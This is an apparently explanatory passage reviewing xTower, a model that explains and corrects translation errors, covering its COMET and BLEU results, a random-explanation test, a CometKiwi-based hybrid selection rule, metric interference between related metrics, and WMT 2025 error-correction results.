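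For German and Chinese, xTower does better when it translates the source from scratch than when it corrects an existing translation. Hebrew is different because the Tower models weren't trained on it. xTower's corrections of translations from Hebrew score 9.8 points above TowerInstruct's own translations. But the uncorrected translations already score 8.8 points above TowerInstruct's, so most of the lead comes from the system that produced them.

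GPT-3.5 Turbo was a reasonable model to compare with xTower in 2024, though much stronger models have since replaced it. It scored higher than xTower in all three directions when translating from scratch. When it corrected translations using xCOMET's marks and explanations, its score fell to 81.6 for German and 79.1 for Chinese. Treviso and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 makes poorer use of the marks and explanations than xTower does. But xTower's scores for translating from scratch, which appear only in the paper's appendix, are also higher than its scores for correcting translations in these two directions.

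The corrections did less well on BLEU, an older metric that counts words and short phrases shared with a reference translation. For English to German, BLEU fell from 39.0 for the originals to 34.1 for the corrections. It also fell for Chinese, from 23.8 to 20.8, but rose slightly for Hebrew. BLEU penalises good translations that use different words from the reference, and it agrees with human judgement less well than COMET does. Still, xTower's fresh German translations scored 40.0, so its usual choice of words can't explain the drop. xCOMET's false alarms can't explain much of it either, because BLEU was only 35.3 when humans marked the errors. The team doesn't discuss the fall.

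They do report that xTower "fixed" 80% of the marked errors for German, 83% for Hebrew and 84% for Chinese, slightly more than GPT-3.5. They measured this by string matching, which only checks whether the marked words are gone. If xTower changed "sleeve juice" to "handle juice", "sleeve" would count as fixed. A good word that xCOMET had marked by mistake would also count as fixed if xTower replaced it with a worse one.

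When xTower had a reference translation in its prompt, its COMET scores rose to 84.6 for German, 89.0 for Hebrew and 83.7 for Chinese. COMET compares the correction with the same reference, so anything xTower copies from it is likely to raise the score. Only 6–18% of the corrections were exact copies, but many others moved closer to the reference. Including a reference may suit someone who already has a good translation, but these scores are weak evidence of how well xTower corrects errors without one.

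### The test with random explanations

To test whether xTower's explanations affect its corrections, the team collected 1,000 explanations for each language pair. They then had xTower correct translations using one of these explanations, chosen at random. For example, the sentence about avalanche beacons might come with an explanation about quotation marks.

COMET fell by the following number of points, compared with xTower's normal corrections:

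| Source of the marks | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Human annotators | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.4 |

xTower uses the text of the explanation when it writes the correction. For Chinese, random explanations lowered the score of the corrections from 79.0 to 72.5, well below the 78.0 of the original translations. The German corrections still scored slightly above the originals with random explanations.

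But the test compares relevant explanations with misleading ones, and comparing them with no explanations would be more useful. If xTower could reach 81.3 for German from the marks alone, good explanations would add nothing, but random ones would still lower the score by 2.5 points. The team could have tested this by training a version of xTower to go straight from the marks to the correction, but they don't report doing so. As with LLMRefine's short labels, the marks alone could well account for some of xTower's gains.

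Treviso and colleagues also found that the largest COMET gains usually came with explanations that annotators had rated as closely related to the error. Good explanations may have helped, but the quality of the original translations could also account for this pattern. Bad translations tend to contain blatant errors, which are easier to explain, and they leave more room for improvement. The team did find better explanations for worse original translations, though the correlation was weak, at −0.15.

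Annotators rated the explanations almost a point higher when the error marks came from people rather than xCOMET, yet the corrections were no better for German, 0.4 points better for Chinese and 0.8 points worse for Hebrew. Because xCOMET marks more words, it may lead xTower to make more changes, including useful ones, which could hide a benefit from better explanations. Even so, human marks would probably have a clearer advantage if explanation quality mattered a great deal.

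### Keeping the good originals

Corrections mostly helped when the original had a COMET score of 80 or less. Above that, it was often better to leave the translation alone. The test data includes work by strong systems such as GPT-4, which a 13-billion-parameter model can easily make worse. (Some of the pattern is probably chance, since an original with a luckily high score is hard to beat.)

The same tendency appears across a decade of WMT contests in automatic post-editing. *Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation above 0.78 between how much editing the original translations needed and how much the best system improved them.

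Treviso and colleagues therefore added what they call a hybrid approach, which uses CometKiwi, a metric that needs no reference, to decide between the original and the correction:

1. If the original's CometKiwi score is above a threshold, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, have xTower write a correction, and use it if its score is higher than the original's.
3. If its score isn't higher, keep the original after all.

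The team chose the threshold using 10% of the data. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 80:

| Original's score | Correction's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | not needed | Keep the original |
| 62 | 75 | Use the correction |
| 71 | 68 | Keep the original |

Ricardo Rei, one of xTower's developers, compared this to how translation companies use human editors. According to Slator's *Unbabel’s New xTOWER LLM Explains Translation Errors*, Rei said that in such a workflow, editing happens only when a quality estimate shows the translation needs it.

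With xCOMET's marks, the rule raised xTower's COMET scores to 82.2 for German, 80.0 for Hebrew and 79.1 for Chinese. The German score matches that of xTower's fresh translations, and the Chinese score is 0.4 points below theirs. GPT-3.5's fresh translations score higher in all three directions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the team didn't try using CometKiwi to choose between the originals and fresh translations.

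They also argue that the rule saves computing time by running xTower only "sporadically". But 51–70% of the final translations were xTower's corrections, depending on the language pair and the source of the marks. xTower must have run even more often than that, because the rule kept the original whenever the correction scored no higher.

The rule depends on CometKiwi's ability to recognise the better translation. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), human editors saw nine candidate translations with their CometKiwi scores and often chose one that didn't have the top score. They could see which system had produced each candidate, which may have influenced their choices. The metrics tested there were better at spotting errors in mediocre translations than at telling good translations apart. CometKiwi may therefore be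 reliable enough to send a poor translation for correction, but less reliable for choosing between the original translation and its correction when both are good.

The IT-Unbabel team used a similar rule at WMT 2024, as Zerva and colleagues describe. The team retrained xTower to correct translations into Hindi and Tamil, then used a quality-estimation model to choose between the original and the correction. The training data this time included translations marked by xCOMET.

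### Choosing and judging with related metrics

The gains from the hybrid rule may also be overstated because CometKiwi chose the translations and COMET, a closely related metric, scored them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. All four authors, including Martins, had worked on xTower.

If CometKiwi overrates a correction that reads smoothly but has the wrong meaning, the rule may select that correction because of the error. If COMET tends to make the same error, it will overrate the selected translation too. This is quite likely, because the two metrics were trained on the same human ratings, as Lavie and colleagues note.

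To measure the effect, Pombal and colleagues had a later Tower model write 20 translations of each text and used COMET to pick one. For English to Chinese, they compared the picks with the model's ordinary output:

| Metric | Change after choosing with COMET |
|---|---|
| COMET | +1.2 |
| CometKiwi | +0.7 |
| BLEURT | −0.3 |
| chrF | −3.5 |

BLEURT is another neural metric, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. COMET rose most, and CometKiwi rose with it even though it wasn't used to choose the translations, so a metric from the same family is a poor check on the result. BLEURT's fall here is an exception, since it moved in the same direction as COMET in the other language pairs. At WMT 2024, a Tower system that chose its translations with COMET came first in every language pair according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges.

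The xTower results contain signs of the same problem. These are the changes when the hybrid rule replaces the practice of always using the correction, with xCOMET's marks:

| Metric | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | +3.1 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| COMET | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| BLEURT | −0.3 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| BLEU | +4.3 | +2.9 | +3.3 |

CometKiwi, the metric used to choose between originals and corrections, rose more than COMET in every translation direction, and BLEURT fell in two of the three. BLEU is harder to interpret. For German, it mostly recovered because the rule put back many of the originals. But for Hebrew it reached 37.4, higher than both the originals (33.5) and the corrections (34.5), so the rule probably did pick some better translations.

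Pombal and colleagues didn't test xTower or its hybrid rule. The effect could be smaller for the hybrid rule because it chooses between two translations rather than among 20. But they warn that the usual conversion from COMET points to human agreement doesn't hold under interference, so we can't use the rule of thumb that a one-point difference is 90% reliable to confirm the hybrid gains.

They propose to correct COMET's scores by using several other metrics to predict what COMET would have given without interference. The corrected scores ranked systems only marginally more accurately than COMET did. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of WMT's translation contest warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidate translations, and said that human judgements would decide the official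 ranking.

### xTower's explanations at WMT 2025

*Leveraging QE-based Explanations for Quality-Informed Corrections* (Sharma, 2025) reports a further test from outside the group, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, corrected translations using xTower's explanations. The prompt included the source, the faulty translation and the explanation, but not xTower's own correction.

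Sharma entered the system in the error-correction task at WMT 2025, which had 1,000 translations from English into each of six languages. Lavie and colleagues ranked the eight systems by the average change in quality. They call the measure ΔCOMET but calculated it with CometKiwi. Here it is on a 100-point scale:

| System | Average change | Change for Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1: fresh translations from six open models | +2.0 | +3.7 |
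| Phrase-S1: OpenAI models improving fluency, with reasoning steps | +0.3 | +3.2 |
| Baseline: Gemma 3 correcting with xCOMET's marks | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Baseline: Gemma 3 translating afresh | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Sharma: Gemini 1.5 Pro with xTower's explanations | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Phrase-S3: OpenAI models correcting only errors | −0.6 | +2.7 |
| Phrase-S2: OpenAI models improving fluency | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| SurreyPAI-S2: a model filling in blanks where the errors were | −1.1 | −1.0 |

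Sharma's system came fifth overall and third among the six submissions. On average it made the translations slightly worse, with a gain only for Icelandic. BLEURT scores fell for all six languages.

Sharma's paper describes "strong and consistent improvements" but gives no scores for the uncorrected translations. It also has no run in which Gemini worked without explanations, so their effect is impossible to isolate. The closest comparison is the baseline in which Gemma 3 received the marks but no explanations. It scored 0.6 points higher, but with a different model.

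xTower had learned to explain errors in only one of the six directions, English to Russian, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But it lost 1.6 points in that direction, and its only gain was on Icelandic, which was new to its explanation training. Several other systems also did best on Icelandic, where the original translations were weaker.

The winning entry used quality scores to select a new translation from one of six open models. Metric interference may have inflated its lead, because CometKiwi was used both to select translations and to evaluate the entries. But its average BLEURT score also rose by one point, the best result of any system. As in the 2024 experiments, translating from scratch worked at least as well as correcting the existing translation.

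This was the first year when most of the translations to be corrected came from large language models, and Lavie and colleagues conclude that automatic post-editors struggle to improve them. xTower may therefore improve current translations less than it improved those in the WMT 2023 data.

Work on correction continues, with and without explanations. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes a two-stage system for specialised texts, in which an MQM diagnosis guides the editing. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, trained its translation model on two kinds of correction task. The model sees the source and a draft in both, and in one of them the draft's errors are marked as minor or major. Neither input includes an explanation.

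WMT26 (2026) has no correction task. In its new third task, systems identify translations that contain no errors and can go to readers unchanged, which is close to the first step of xTower's hybrid rule.
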